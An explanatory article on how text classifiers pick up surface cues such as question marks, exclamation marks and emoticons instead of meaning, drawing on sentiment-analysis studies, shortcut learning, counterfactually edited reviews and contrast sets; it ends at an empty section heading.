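# Text classifiers that respond to punctuation and other surface patterns instead of meaning

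## What a text classifier is and what a surface cue is

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of labels. Spam filters are text classifiers, and so are programs that sort film reviews into positive and negative or flag comments as toxic. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, describe this as one case of assigning a category to an input, alongside recognising a face, sorting the mail and grading homework. A classifier can often score well without understanding the texts, because texts with one label tend to differ from the rest in ways that have little to do with meaning. They may be longer, for example, or contain more exclamation marks. A surface cue is a property of this sort, which a program can detect without interpreting what the text means.

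Most classifiers learn from examples. People collect a few thousand texts and give each the right label, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The program receives each text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. A lecture from the University of Toronto (2026) counts a word and the comma after it as two tokens, so punctuation enters the calculation in the same way as words. The simplest kind of classifier gives every token a weight. It adds up the weights of the tokens in a review and outputs "negative" if the sum passes a threshold. Training raises the weights of tokens that help to pick out negative reviews. A language model has millions or billions of adjustable numbers and can take account of word order and context, but training it as a classifier works on the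 same principle. The procedure reduces wrong answers on the examples, without any restriction on which features of the text it uses.

Developers hold back part of the collection and test the program on it to find out whether it has learned anything beyond the training examples. Usually they shuffle all the texts and split them at random, say 80% for training and 20% for testing. The share of test texts that the program labels correctly is its accuracy. This test can detect a program that has only memorised its training texts, but not one that has learned a peculiarity of the whole collection. A random split puts the peculiarity into both parts in about the same proportion, so relying on it raises the score in the test as well as in training.

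### A rule that uses only question marks

Suppose there are 1,000 film reviews, half of them negative. The figures below are invented, but one of the first studies of film reviews, in 2002, found that question marks were a useful sign of a negative review.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| With a question mark | 300 | 150 |
| Without | 200 | 350 |

The rule "a question mark means negative, no question mark means positive" correctly classifies 300 + 350 = 650 of the 1,000 reviews, or 65%, where guessing would get 50%. It ignores everything else in the review. If we split the 1,000 reviews at random, the rule will score about 65% on each part, give or take a few points due to chance.

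Accuracy alone can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose reviewers keep the same habits but only 100 of the 1,000 reviews are negative. Question marks now appear in 60 negative and 270 positive reviews, and the rule is right 69% of the time, whereas always answering "positive" would be right 90% of the time. Two other measures don't change with the share of negative reviews. One is the odds ratio, which compares the odds of a negative label with and without the cue. In the table these odds are 300 to 150 and 200 to 350, so the ratio is 3.5; a ratio of 1 would mean that the cue carries no information about the label. With only 100 negative reviews, the ratio is still 3.5.

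The other measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the chance that a classifier ranks a random example of the class it is meant to detect (here, the negative reviews) above a random example of the other class. Ties count half, as the textbook chapter *ROC Curves and AUC* explains. The probability that a random negative review has a question mark and a random positive one doesn't is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The two tie with probability 0.46, and half of that is 0.23, so the AUC is 0.42 + 0.23 = 0.65. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1.

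If the question mark were the only token, logistic regression, a common weighted-sum classifier, would give it a weight equal to the natural log of the odds ratio, ln 3.5, or about 1.25. If the classifier is also trained on the words of the reviews, that weight will change, perhaps to almost zero, because it then reflects only the predictive information the question mark adds to the words.

All of this holds for one collection. On another website, where question marks are equally common in positive and negative reviews, the same rule's accuracy drops to 50%. If question marks there appear in 150 negative and 300 positive reviews, its accuracy is 35%, worse than random guessing. Testing on data from a different source can therefore expose a flawed rule that would pass a held-out test from the same source.

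### When a correlation is spurious

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), which presents a method for finding such cues automatically, gives the statistical part of the definition as P(label | a) ≠ P(label), where a is an attribute of the text. In the table, 300 of the 450 reviews with a question mark are negative, so P(negative | question mark) is two thirds, compared with one half for reviews in general. The formula alone is too broad, because the word "amazing" also changes the odds of a positive label, and few people would call that spurious.

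Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that in a language-understanding task every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, even the one between "amazing" and a positive label, because a competent reader knows that the word can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. They grant that the correlation is useful to someone who only wants reviews sorted accurately, but they object that it lets a machine get credit for understanding when it has only picked up word frequencies.

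Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, thinks this loses a useful distinction. In a collection where both "pizza" and "amazing" go with positive reviews, replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the sentence positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. Eisenstein also uses a toy grammar to show that single words carry no information about the label only if everything, including the use of negation, is perfectly balanced, which real text hardly ever is. On this view, counts of words and labels can't settle which correlations are spurious without knowledge of what the task is about. This is close to how other fields use the term. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that in statistics and most sciences, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. For example, high tides may go with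 bright nights, but the moon accounts for both.

A correlation between a cue a and a label is spurious if P(label | a) differs from P(label) even though the task does not concern a. Question marks in reviews mostly fit this definition. "Why did anyone make this film" is equally negative with or without the mark. Judging a review is not the same task as counting its question marks, although a question mark can sometimes change the verdict, as in "A masterpiece?" and "A masterpiece."

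*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, distinguishes two origins of such correlations. Some exist in the world. For example, waterbirds spend more time in front of water, and disappointed reviewers may ask more rhetorical questions. Others arise from how the data was collected, as when only the photographs of waterbirds happen to carry the photographer's signature. The difference matters for testing because switching to data from another source will usually remove a correlation created by collection, but a habit shared by reviewers everywhere may still be present in the new data and continue to inflate the classifier's score.

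Collecting more data in the same biased way does not remove the bias. Gardner and colleagues model the bias as a person who discards certain examples. If question marks are equally common in positive and negative reviews before collection, but the collector discards a positive review containing one with probability r and draws another, negative reviews will make up 1/(2 − r) of the collected reviews with a question mark. For r = ½ that is two thirds, the same share as in the table. Gathering ten times as many reviews this way would not change the share, but it would make it more certain that the link is not due to chance. The z-statistic, which measures how far a proportion lies from the one expected by chance, would rise from about 7 with 450 reviews containing a question mark to about 22 with 4,500.

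### From correlation to shortcut

A shortcut is a decision rule, learned by a model, that relies on a spurious correlation in the data. The term "shortcut learning" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which describes shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions.

Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example using pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. A small neural network classified new pictures with the same arrangement very well. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned their positions. At least three rules fit the original pictures, one based on shape, one on position and one on the number of white pixels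 (moons are smaller than stars), and no test drawn from the same source can show which rule a network has learned. The researchers also describe a medical case, in which a classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because rates differed between hospitals.

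Training can end up with a shortcut even when the same text contains better evidence, partly because the objective does not forbid it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* also points to a preference for simple rules. If the cue is easier to learn than the intended feature, training tends to find the cue first. For example, detecting a question mark requires looking at only one token, whereas working out that a reviewer is being ironic requires most of the sentence and some knowledge of films. A noisy intended feature makes the problem worse, since the cue may then predict the label better than the real evidence does. Very large models can also memorise the few training examples where the cue predicts the wrong label, so they never need to learn the harder rule.

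### Three claims that need separate evidence

Question marks can predict the label without the classifier using them, and a classifier that uses them may also use other information. Counting is enough to show that question marks predict the label. Another way to test whether surface cues predict the label is to train a deliberately crude classifier. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) does this with benchmarks for language models, training a logistic regression to predict the correct answers from only single words and pairs of adjacent words in the questions. A high score counts against the benchmark, but it is not evidence about how any particular language model reached its answers.

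Testing the second claim, that a classifier relies on a cue, requires editing the text. Ravuru and Srivastava did this with MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which a classifier decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In MNLI, the word "never" is associated with contradiction at an odds ratio of 2.86. They took ten patterns with a strong statistical link to a label, had a language model edit each one out while keeping the relation between the sentences, and measured how much the classifier's prediction changed. BERT, a language model from 2018, depended on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a better-trained successor, depended on six. Neither depended on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although its odds ratio was 10.01. A strong correlation in the data is therefore a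 reason to run the test, but it doesn't show that a classifier uses the pattern. The test is also imperfect, as Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge, because an edit that removes one pattern cannot hold everything else in the sentence fixed.

The third claim is the one people most often make too quickly. On SNLI, an older collection of the same type, a classifier that sees only the second sentence reaches 70% accuracy, because the people who wrote those sentences left traces of the label in them (annotation artefacts). This does not show that a classifier given both sentences, which reaches 91%, also ignores the first one. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They picked pairs that were likely to contain such traces and rewrote the first sentence so that the correct label changed, leaving the second untouched.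 A model that used only the second sentence would have kept its old answer, but RoBERTa gave the new correct answer in about 73% of 300 such pairs.

Accuracy was between 76% and 90% for five of the six kinds of label change, but only 42% when a neutral pair was changed so that the second sentence followed from the first. So the model used the first sentence, though less reliably than the paper's title suggests. A follow-up with more tasks and datasets, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that models given the full input may still rely on the partial cue, depending on the task and the data.

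Researchers usually compare classifiers that rely on surface cues to Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Berlin in 1904. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with a hoof, and a commission of thirteen found no trickery. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911; first published in German in 1907) reports the tests that Pfungst ran in autumn 1904. When Hans was shown a number on a card, he tapped it correctly 98% of the time if the questioner knew the number and 8% if nobody present did. He gave the right answer 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when large blinders blocked his view. Hans was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made unintentionally when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst then gave the signal on purpose. He asked for 13 but stayed bent forward until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20.

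## Question marks, exclamation marks and emoticons in early sentiment classifiers

Sentiment classification is the task of deciding whether a text is positive or negative about its subject. In *Thumbs up?* (2002), Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan tested whether methods that sorted articles by topic could also sort film reviews by verdict. Keywords can often identify a topic, but people can express an opinion without them, as in the paper's example "How could anyone sit through this movie?", which is damning but contains no obviously negative word.

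They took the reviews from a newsgroup archive on the Internet Movie Database and kept only those with a star or numerical rating. A program converted each rating into a label and then deleted it from the text so that classifiers couldn't use it. To keep a few prolific reviewers from dominating the data, they accepted fewer than 20 reviews per author for each label. That left 752 negative and 1,301 positive reviews by 144 people. They randomly selected 700 of each.

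### Three word lists

Before training any classifiers, Pang and colleagues asked two graduate students in computer science to list words that would indicate a positive or negative opinion in a review. A simple program counted the positive and negative words in each review and chose the label with the higher count. The researchers then made a third list themselves, after a quick look at word frequencies in the whole collection, including the test reviews.

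| List | Positive items | Negative items | Ties | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First student | dazzling, brilliant, phenomenal, excellent, fantastic | suck, terrible, awful, unwatchable, hideous | 75% | 58% |
| Second student | gripping, riveting, cool, excellent and 7 others | bad, cliched, sucks, boring, stupid, slow | 39% | 64% |
| Chosen with the data | love, wonderful, best, great, superb, still, beautiful | bad, worst, stupid, waste, boring, ?, ! | 16% | 69% |

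A tie usually meant that a review contained nothing from the list. Ties went to whichever label gave the better score, so at least half of them came out right. Among reviews that weren't ties, the first student's list was therefore correct for at most 82%, and the other two lists for at most 73%. So the third list was probably not much more reliable than the others when a review contained something from it, but far more reviews did. Length can't explain this, since the second student's list had 17 words and the third had 14 items. The two punctuation marks probably helped, because a long review of any film is likely to contain one, while most reviews don't contain a word like "mesmerizing".

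Pang and colleagues did not report a score for the list without the punctuation marks, so how much the marks helped is unknown. The 69% accuracy also overstates how well the list works, because they had seen the test reviews when they chose the items. They used the list as a baseline that might be hard for a trained classifier to beat.

Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan (2002) doubted that anyone would have proposed "?" or "still" as indicators of sentiment from intuition, though both made sense to them afterwards. The question mark tends to occur in sentences like "What was the director thinking?", and "still" in sentences like "Still, though, it was worth seeing". They did not explain the exclamation mark.

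Two examples show how the third list works. "How could anyone sit through this movie?" contains no positive items and one negative item, the question mark, so the program correctly labels it negative. Without the question mark, the count would be tied at zero. "What a great film! Beautiful!" contains two positive items, "great" and "beautiful", and two exclamation marks, which count as negative, so the program scores this enthusiastic text as a tie. With full stops instead, it would be positive by two to zero.

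Lee's short position paper *A Matter of Opinion* (2004) reported that, in the same line of research, "still" followed by a comma had turned out to be a better sign of a positive opinion than the word "good". An example is "Still, despite these flaws, I'd go with this laptop". The comma helps because it separates this use of "still" from others, such as "the plot still makes no sense", where the word doesn't mark a concession. A program that counts "still" and commas separately can't use this difference; it has to treat the pair as a unit. Lee gave no figures, so the size of the advantage is unclear. Researchers later found sentiment represented at commas inside a language model too, but the comma Lee described is part of how English marks a concession.

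### Classifiers that learn a weight for every token

Pang and colleagues then used three standard training methods to select the items and their weights. They used the 16,165 tokens, including punctuation marks, that appeared at least four times in the collection. They divided the reviews into three parts, trained on two and tested on the third, and averaged the results over the three possible choices of test part.

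The simplest method, Naive Bayes, compares how common a token is in negative and in positive reviews. Suppose question marks make up 0.4% of the tokens in negative reviews and 0.2% in positive ones. Each question mark then doubles the odds that a review is negative, which adds ln 2 (about 0.69) to the log odds. The method picks the label c with the largest value of log P(c) + Σ nᵢ log P(fᵢ | c), where nᵢ is the number of times token fᵢ occurs in the review. It sets each weight separately, assuming that tokens occur independently of one another once the label is known. If question marks often appear with "why" and "thinking", the method counts all three as separate evidence even when they come from the same complaint.

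Maximum entropy classification, which is equivalent to logistic regression when there are two labels, fits all the weights jointly, so tokens that usually appear together split the weight between them. A support vector machine (SVM) also adds up weights, but sets them to leave the widest possible gap between the positive and negative reviews.

| What the classifier could use | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy | SVM |
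|---|---|---|---|
| How often each token occurs | 78.7% | not run | 72.8% |
| Whether each token occurs | 81.0% | 80.4% | 82.9% |
| Whether each token or pair of adjacent tokens occurs | 80.6% | 80.8% | 82.7% |
| Only pairs | 77.3% | 77.4% | 77.1% |
| Only the 2,633 adjectives | 77.0% | 77.7% | 75.1% |
| Only the 2,633 most frequent tokens | 80.3% | 81.0% | 81.4% |

The best result, 82.9%, came from an SVM that ignored counts, so it treated ten question marks in a review the same as one. In the last two rows, tokens chosen only for their frequency did better than an equal number of adjectives with every method, although adjectives seem the obvious place to look for opinions and the students had listed little else. Very frequent tokens include function words and punctuation, but the comparison doesn't show which of them made the difference.

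The study also does not show how much the best classifier relied on question marks. They were among its features, and frequency counts had linked them to negative reviews, but Pang and colleagues published no weights and did not retrain the classifier without punctuation.

### What the word counts leave out

These classifiers treat a review as a bag of words, recording which tokens it contains but not their order. "The critics hated it, but I loved it" and "The critics loved it, but I hated it" contain the same tokens, so every classifier in the second row of the table must give them the same label. Pairs of adjacent tokens distinguish the two sentences ("I loved" versus "I hated"), but adding pairs did not improve accuracy on the reviews.

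Pang and colleagues also tried to handle negation by tagging every word between a negation such as "isn't" and the next punctuation mark, so that "good" in "isn't very good" became a different token from "good" elsewhere. Punctuation therefore also served as a rough guide to where the negation ended. The tags made almost no difference to the results.

Pang and colleagues read through the collection and found a common type of review, which they called the "thwarted expectations" narrative, that a bag-of-words classifier would presumably misclassify. In one example, the reviewer writes that a film should be brilliant, with a great plot, first-grade actors and a good supporting cast, and then adds, "However, it can't hold up". Nearly all the opinion words are positive, but the verdict is negative. In another, a reviewer who hates the Spice Girls calls their film awful and its plot terrible,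 and ends with "But I loved it". In a related pattern, a reviewer praises Julie Delpy at length as a good actor trapped in a bad film. Human readers understand these reviews easily because they can tell which sentences give the verdict on the film. Pang and colleagues concluded that a program would need to work out what each sentence is about. They did not measure how often such reviews were misclassified, but later researchers tested the problem more directly by rewriting reviews to reverse their verdict.

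Read (2005), in *Using Emoticons to reduce Dependency in Machine Learning Techniques for Sentiment Classification*, tested how well classifiers trained on one set of texts worked on others. An SVM trained on the 2002 reviews scored 81.5% on reviews from the same collection, 77.5% on film reviews written in 2003 and 2004, and 63.6% on news articles. Naive Bayes fell further, from 78.9% to 53.2% on the news articles, which is close to guessing. Read suggested that a classifier may learn words tied to particular films. For example, if a popular film about mountaineering has a stirring scene with an ice axe, the classifier may learn "ice-axe" as a positive word. This was a conjecture. Read ran one small test, replacing all proper names in the newer reviews with placeholders, and found no significant difference. However, this would have removed only names, such as those of actors and directors,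 and not words like "ice-axe".

### The exclamation mark as an amplifier

In VADER (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014), a sentiment program that runs on hand-written rules, exclamation marks make a score more extreme without changing its direction. The program starts with a dictionary of about 7,500 words, abbreviations and emoticons. Ten people rated each entry from −4 to +4, which gave "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1, "horrible" −2.5 and the frowning face :( −2.2. The exclamation mark rule is one of five that adjust scores for context. Others strengthen a word written in capitals and reverse a word that is negated.

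To measure the size of the effect, the researchers took 30 tweets and wrote six to ten versions of each, changing only the punctuation, the capitals or an intensifying word. One tweet appeared as "Yay. Another good phone interview." and again with one or two exclamation marks after each phrase. They mixed these 200 versions with 800 ordinary tweets and had 30 people rate the strength of feeling in all of them. On average, the first exclamation mark raised the rating by 0.291, the second by a further 0.215 and the third by 0.208. The increases were the same for positive and negative tweets. Writing a key word in capitals raised the rating by 0.733.

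These averages became constants in the program. "The food here is good!!!" scores 1.9 + 0.291 + 0.215 + 0.208 = 2.614, before VADER rescales the total to lie between −1 and 1. With "horrible" in place of "good", the score is −2.5 − 0.714 = −3.214. "What a great film! Beautiful!", which tied on the 14-item list, comes out clearly positive. But VADER's rule only strengthens emotion already expressed by a word, so it has no effect on "How could anyone sit through this movie?", which the cruder list classifies correctly.

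VADER's rule and the 14-item list do not contradict each other. Hutto and Gilbert measured how adding a mark to a fixed text changes a reader's impression, while Pang and colleagues counted which reviews contained the mark. An exclamation mark could strengthen every sentence it appears in and still be more common in negative reviews, if angry reviewers use it more than pleased ones. In a collection of fan letters, the mark would presumably be linked with positive sentiment instead, while its effect on readers might well stay the same. This is a reason to regard the strengthening as part of the mark's meaning, and the link with negative reviews as a fact about one group of reviewers.

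VADER achieved an F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, of 0.96 when sorting tweets into positive, negative and neutral, compared with 0.84 for individual human raters, though the test set included the 200 versions written to test the rules as well as 4,000 real tweets. When Hutto and Gilbert added the rules to other dictionaries and to trained classifiers, F1 rose by 2.1% on average. That increase comes from all five rules, so the part due to exclamation marks must be smaller.

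### Emoticons as automatic labels

People who write online often add an emoticon, a face made of keyboard characters such as :) or :(. Researchers short of training data can treat it as a sentiment label supplied by the writer, who knows what the text was meant to convey. To build such a training set, Read collected 13,000 extracts from Usenet messages containing a smile and 13,000 containing a frown, then removed the emoticons. An SVM trained on the remaining text could tell which emoticon had been there 70.1% of the time, but its accuracy on the 2002 film reviews was only 54.0%. Read attributed this partly to vocabulary, since the training extracts covered only 41% of the distinct words in the reviews, and partly to noise, such as a frown that one writer had put after thanking someone for being "really encouraging".

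Go, Bhayani and Huang applied the idea to Twitter in 2009, on a much larger scale. According to the reading notes in necromuralist's *Twitter Sentiment Classification Using Distant Supervision*, they queried Twitter for :) and :( every two minutes until they had 800,000 positive and 800,000 negative tweets. They dropped retweets, duplicates and tweets that contained both kinds of emoticon, and replaced usernames and links with placeholders. They also removed the emoticons. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue still offers the collection in this form, under the name Sentiment140.

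Go, Bhayani and Huang had to remove the emoticons from their training tweets because the emoticons had determined the labels. Otherwise, the rule ":) means positive" would have been right about every training example, and a classifier could have relied on it and learned little else. The harm would depend on the training method. Naive Bayes sets each weight separately, so the words would keep roughly the weights they have without the emoticons. Maximum entropy fits the weights together, so it would give most of the weight to the emoticons and too little to the words to sort tweets without emoticons. *Experimenting with Distant Supervision for Emotion Classification* (Purver and Battersby, 2012) reports that, with the emoticons removed, Go, Bhayani and Huang reached 83.0% with maximum entropy on words and word pairs, and 82.2% with an SVM on words alone.

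Hiding emoticons or hashtags from a classifier does not remove the other patterns that accompany them. Purver and Battersby trained classifiers to recognise six emotions, using either emoticons or hashtags such as #happy as labels, and always hid the label from the classifier. A classifier trained to pick out happy tweets by emoticon scored 79.8% on other emoticon-labelled tweets but 67.7% on tweets labelled by hashtag, where guessing would score 50%. For surprise, the score fell from 77.4% to 51.9%. The classifiers had evidently learned some patterns specific to the labelling convention. People who type :) may write differently from those who type #happy, or about different things. The conventions also differ in meaning. Advertisers used #surprise to promise customers a surprise, and Purver and Battersby suspected that some #angry tweets were about the game Angry Birds.

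### How much feeling the marks carry

Removing emoticons from a text makes sense when they are used as labels, but otherwise it may discard evidence. *Exploiting Emoticons in Sentiment Analysis* criticises the common practice of deleting typographical symbols before analysis, since an emoticon may signal the sentiment the writer intended.

Wang and Castanon (2015), in *Sentiment Expression via Emoticons on Social Media*, measured how much sentiment is lost when emoticons are removed from tweets. They picked 500 tweets with emoticons at random from a single day and had them labelled twice, with the emoticons and without. With them, 343 tweets were labelled positive, 101 negative and 56 neither or unclear. Without them, only 165 were positive and 57 negative. Of the 444 tweets that had expressed a clear feeling, half (222) no longer did. Only six switched to the opposite label, so the words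 rarely contradicted the emoticon.

Earlier experiments, which Purver and Battersby summarise, had mostly found a weaker role for emoticons. In a study of instant messages from 2002, emoticons made positive messages more positive and negative ones more negative, much as Hutto and Gilbert found for exclamation marks. A 2001 study found that words affected the interpretation more than emoticons did, though a negative emoticon tended to make it more negative. Both sets of results may be right, because an emoticon can strengthen a feeling only if the words already express one, and the words in a tweet of at most 140 characters often express none. For example, "Exam results tomorrow" is neutral, but adding :( makes it negative.

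Wang and Castanon also trained Naive Bayes classifiers on the two versions, and accuracy fell from 78% to 61% without emoticons. This drop overstates the loss, because the labels had changed along with the text. Always answering "positive" would have been right for 69% of the original tweets, and always answering "neither or unclear" for 56% of the stripped ones. The classifiers' advantage over these baselines shrank from about nine percentage points to five, and with only 500 tweets, even that difference is uncertain.

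Using the emoticon in tweets like these is part of the task, not a shortcut. The frown in the tweet about exam results is the only sign of the writer's mood, unlike the question mark in "How could anyone sit through this movie?" How reliably a symbol indicates sentiment can also vary from text to text. When Wang and Castanon asked 31 people to classify 34 common emoticons, nearly everyone agreed on :) and :(, but they disagreed about many others. More people classified the tearful smile :') as positive than as anything else, yet in actual tweets it appeared among words like "miss", "sorry" and "sad". Emoticons are also rare. Wang and Castanon found about 8.6 million in roughly 1.5 billion tweets from March 2015, or fewer than six per thousand, so a classifier had to rely on other evidence for nearly all tweets.

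## Movie reviews rewritten to reverse their verdict

A classifier can sort film reviews well by learning which kinds of film people like, even if it ignores the reviewer's opinion. To separate the type of film from the reviewer's opinion, researchers can reverse a review's verdict and leave the rest of the text unchanged. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had people make these edits by hand.

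The researchers drew 2,500 reviews, half of them positive, from a public collection of Internet Movie Database (IMDb) reviews, after excluding the longest fifth to keep the editing manageable. Two workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, edited each review to make the opposite label apply. They had to keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Each edit took about five minutes and paid $0.65. The researchers read all the edits and rejected about 2%. For 60 reviews neither edit was acceptable, which left 2,440 pairs of an original and an edited review. They used 1,707 pairs for training, 488 for testing and the rest for tuning.

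Some editors swapped an adjective, turning a "thoroughly captivating" thriller into a "thoroughly mind numbing" one. Others were more indirect. One changed a landscape that "is fantastic" into one that "is supposed to be fantastic", and another raised a rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8. A third put the words "deep" and "realistic" in quotation marks and added "(who are they kidding?)", so that punctuation helped reverse the verdict. Two editors of the same review rarely changed the same words. Of the positions that either editor changed, both changed about a quarter on average, and only 16% in the longest reviews. A review usually expresses its verdict in many places and can be reversed in many ways.

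### Accuracy on original and edited reviews

Kaushik and colleagues trained five classifiers. The support vector machine (SVM) and Naive Bayes are bag-of-words methods like those of 2002. The Bi-LSTM is a small neural network that uses word order and was trained only on the reviews. ELMo and BERT are language models that had already been trained on a large amount of general text, a step called pretraining.

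| Accuracy in % | SVM | Naive Bayes | Bi-LSTM | ELMo | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on originals, tested on originals | 80.0 | 74.9 | 79.3 | 81.9 | 87.4 |
| Trained on originals, tested on edited | 51.0 | 47.3 | 55.7 | 66.7 | 82.2 |
| Trained on edited, tested on originals | 58.3 | 50.9 | 62.5 | 63.8 | 80.4 |
| Trained on edited, tested on edited | 91.2 | 88.7 | 89.1 | 82.0 | 90.8 |
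| Trained on both, tested on originals | 83.7 | 86.1 | 81.5 | 85.0 | 88.5 |
| Trained on both, tested on edited | 87.3 | 91.2 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 95.1 |

The SVM used some of the words that the editors changed, even though its 51% accuracy on edited reviews is about what chance would give. If it had relied only on words that the editors left alone, it would have given both versions of each review the same label. It would then have been wrong about every edited review whose original it got right, which was about 80% of them, and its accuracy on edited reviews would have been about 20%. Since it was right about 80% of the originals and 51% of the edited versions, it must have been right about both in at least 31% of pairs. For BERT, the same calculation gives at least 70%. All five classifiers therefore responded to the verdict to some degree, and BERT did so far more reliably than the others.

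The drop in accuracy also reflects two weaknesses. A classifier may give weight to words that have nothing to do with the verdict, and it may misread the words that do. "Supposed to be fantastic" still contains "fantastic", so an SVM that used only opinion words would probably get it wrong too. Kaushik and colleagues partly separated these weaknesses by deleting the passages that editors had changed, training on the remaining text and testing on complete reviews. The SVM, Naive Bayes and Bi-LSTM scored 58% to 60%, so the leftover text carries some information about the label, although it would fit either verdict. BERT and ELMo scored about 50%, so they learned nothing useful from the leftover text.

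### Neutral words with weight

The words that the bag-of-words classifiers weighted heavily included "romantic", "life", "my", "both" and "it" as signs of a positive review, and "horror", "script", "minutes", "effort" and "your" as signs of a negative one. Some of these have a plausible explanation. Horror films may get worse reviews on average, and people who mention minutes may be complaining about wasted time. But naming the genre doesn't make a review of a horror film more negative.

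Training on both the original and edited reviews removes this kind of link almost automatically. In an invented example, "horror" appears in 100 original reviews, 70 of them negative. Editors reverse all the verdicts but keep the word, so it also appears in 100 edited reviews, 70 of them positive. Combined, the reviews containing "horror" are split evenly between 100 negative and 100 positive, so the word no longer predicts the verdict. In the edited reviews alone, "horror" is associated with positive verdicts, which helps to explain why classifiers trained only on those reviews did badly on the originals.

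Kaushik and colleagues explain the effect by saying that the editors never changed such words. This can't be quite right for "even", which is on their list of seemingly irrelevant words that predicted a negative review. By their own count, "even" was also among the ten words that editors deleted most often when they made a negative review positive. The word isn't neutral when it is part of a criticism, as in "not even funny", so editors had reason to delete it.

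The combined training set was twice as large as the original one, so the fair comparison is with classifiers trained on the same number of original reviews, about 3,400. On original test reviews, combined training lowered the accuracy of the SVM and BERT by less than two percentage points each and raised that of the other three classifiers. On edited reviews, it raised the SVM's accuracy from 54.3% to 87.3% and BERT's from 86.1% to 95.1%. Training on 19,000 original reviews helped the SVM and BERT less, bringing them to 60.9% and 88.3% on edited reviews, while Naive Bayes fell to 42.8%, below its score with 1,707 original reviews.

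Kaushik and colleagues also tested all five classifiers on Amazon product reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews of businesses, and combined training gave the better result in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On Amazon reviews, Naive Bayes rose from 66.9% to 82.6% and BERT from 80.0% to 85.1%. These gains matter more than the gain on edited reviews, which may come partly from the editors' habits. When they made a review positive, the words they inserted most often included "great", "good", "best" and "amazing". The edits also left traces that let a BERT classifier tell an edited review from an original 77% of the time.

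The benefit may not carry over to other tasks. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that edited examples were no more useful for training sentence-pair classifiers than the same number of ordinary new ones, and sometimes made the classifiers less robust.

### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, used edited texts only for testing. A contrast set is a test example together with one or more slightly altered versions of it, usually with a different correct label. Researchers who knew the task well made the edits, because it is hard to explain to paid workers what a dataset is meant to test. They did not check each edit against a classifier, to avoid tailoring the test to one model's mistakes.

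One of the IMDb reviews is about a film by a director named Park. In the original, all Park's effort adds up "to so very little", the premise is promising, the gags are copious, and the film "fails miserably" to connect with its audience. In the altered version, the effort comes to fruition, the premise is perfect, the gags are hilarious, and the film creates a deep connection. Both versions include the remark that Park can hardly be faulted for ambition or vision.

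A BERT classifier trained on ordinary IMDb reviews scored 93.8% on the original test reviews and 84.2% on 488 altered ones. Researchers on the project scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the altered versions in a sample of at least 100 pairs, so the altered reviews were not simply harder to read or badly labelled. None of the researchers judged their own edits.

Gardner and colleagues prefer a stricter measure they call consistency, the share of sets in which the classifier gets every version right. BERT's consistency on the IMDb reviews was 77.8%. It misclassified about 6% of originals and 16% of altered reviews, and it failed on about 22% of pairs. If its 93.8% accuracy on originals also holds for the originals of these 488 reviews, the two kinds of mistake hardly ever occurred in the same pair, so BERT gave both versions the same label in nearly every pair it failed.

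BERT did better here than models did on most of the study's other nine datasets. On one reading-comprehension test that involves arithmetic, for example, the score fell by 26 points and consistency was 39%. Gardner and colleagues also point out that a contrast set can only reveal failure. A classifier that passes has handled only the edits someone thought of, out of the many ways to alter a review.

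In 2020, researchers had good reason to edit the reviews by hand. They wrote that a program able to change a text's correct label would usually need to be able to do the classification task already. Language models can now do this editing. In *iFlip* (2026), three open models rewrite IMDb reviews and other texts so that their labels change. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), a model first classifies a review and then has to make the smallest edit that would reverse its own answer. In one example, the model had to reverse "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience", and wrote that the movie was "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". This reverses the verdict but keeps hardly anything of the original sentence except its subject.

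Language models can also make changes that nobody asked for when they edit text. In *Reasoning Beyond Labels* (2025), a model rewrote informal messages, some of which mixed languages, to reverse their sentiment. It often produced the intended sentiment, but it also spelled out local shorthand, translated passages into English or rewrote them in standard Swahili. If a classifier then gets such a message wrong, the cause may be the reversed sentiment or the change of language.

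### What stop words alone reveal

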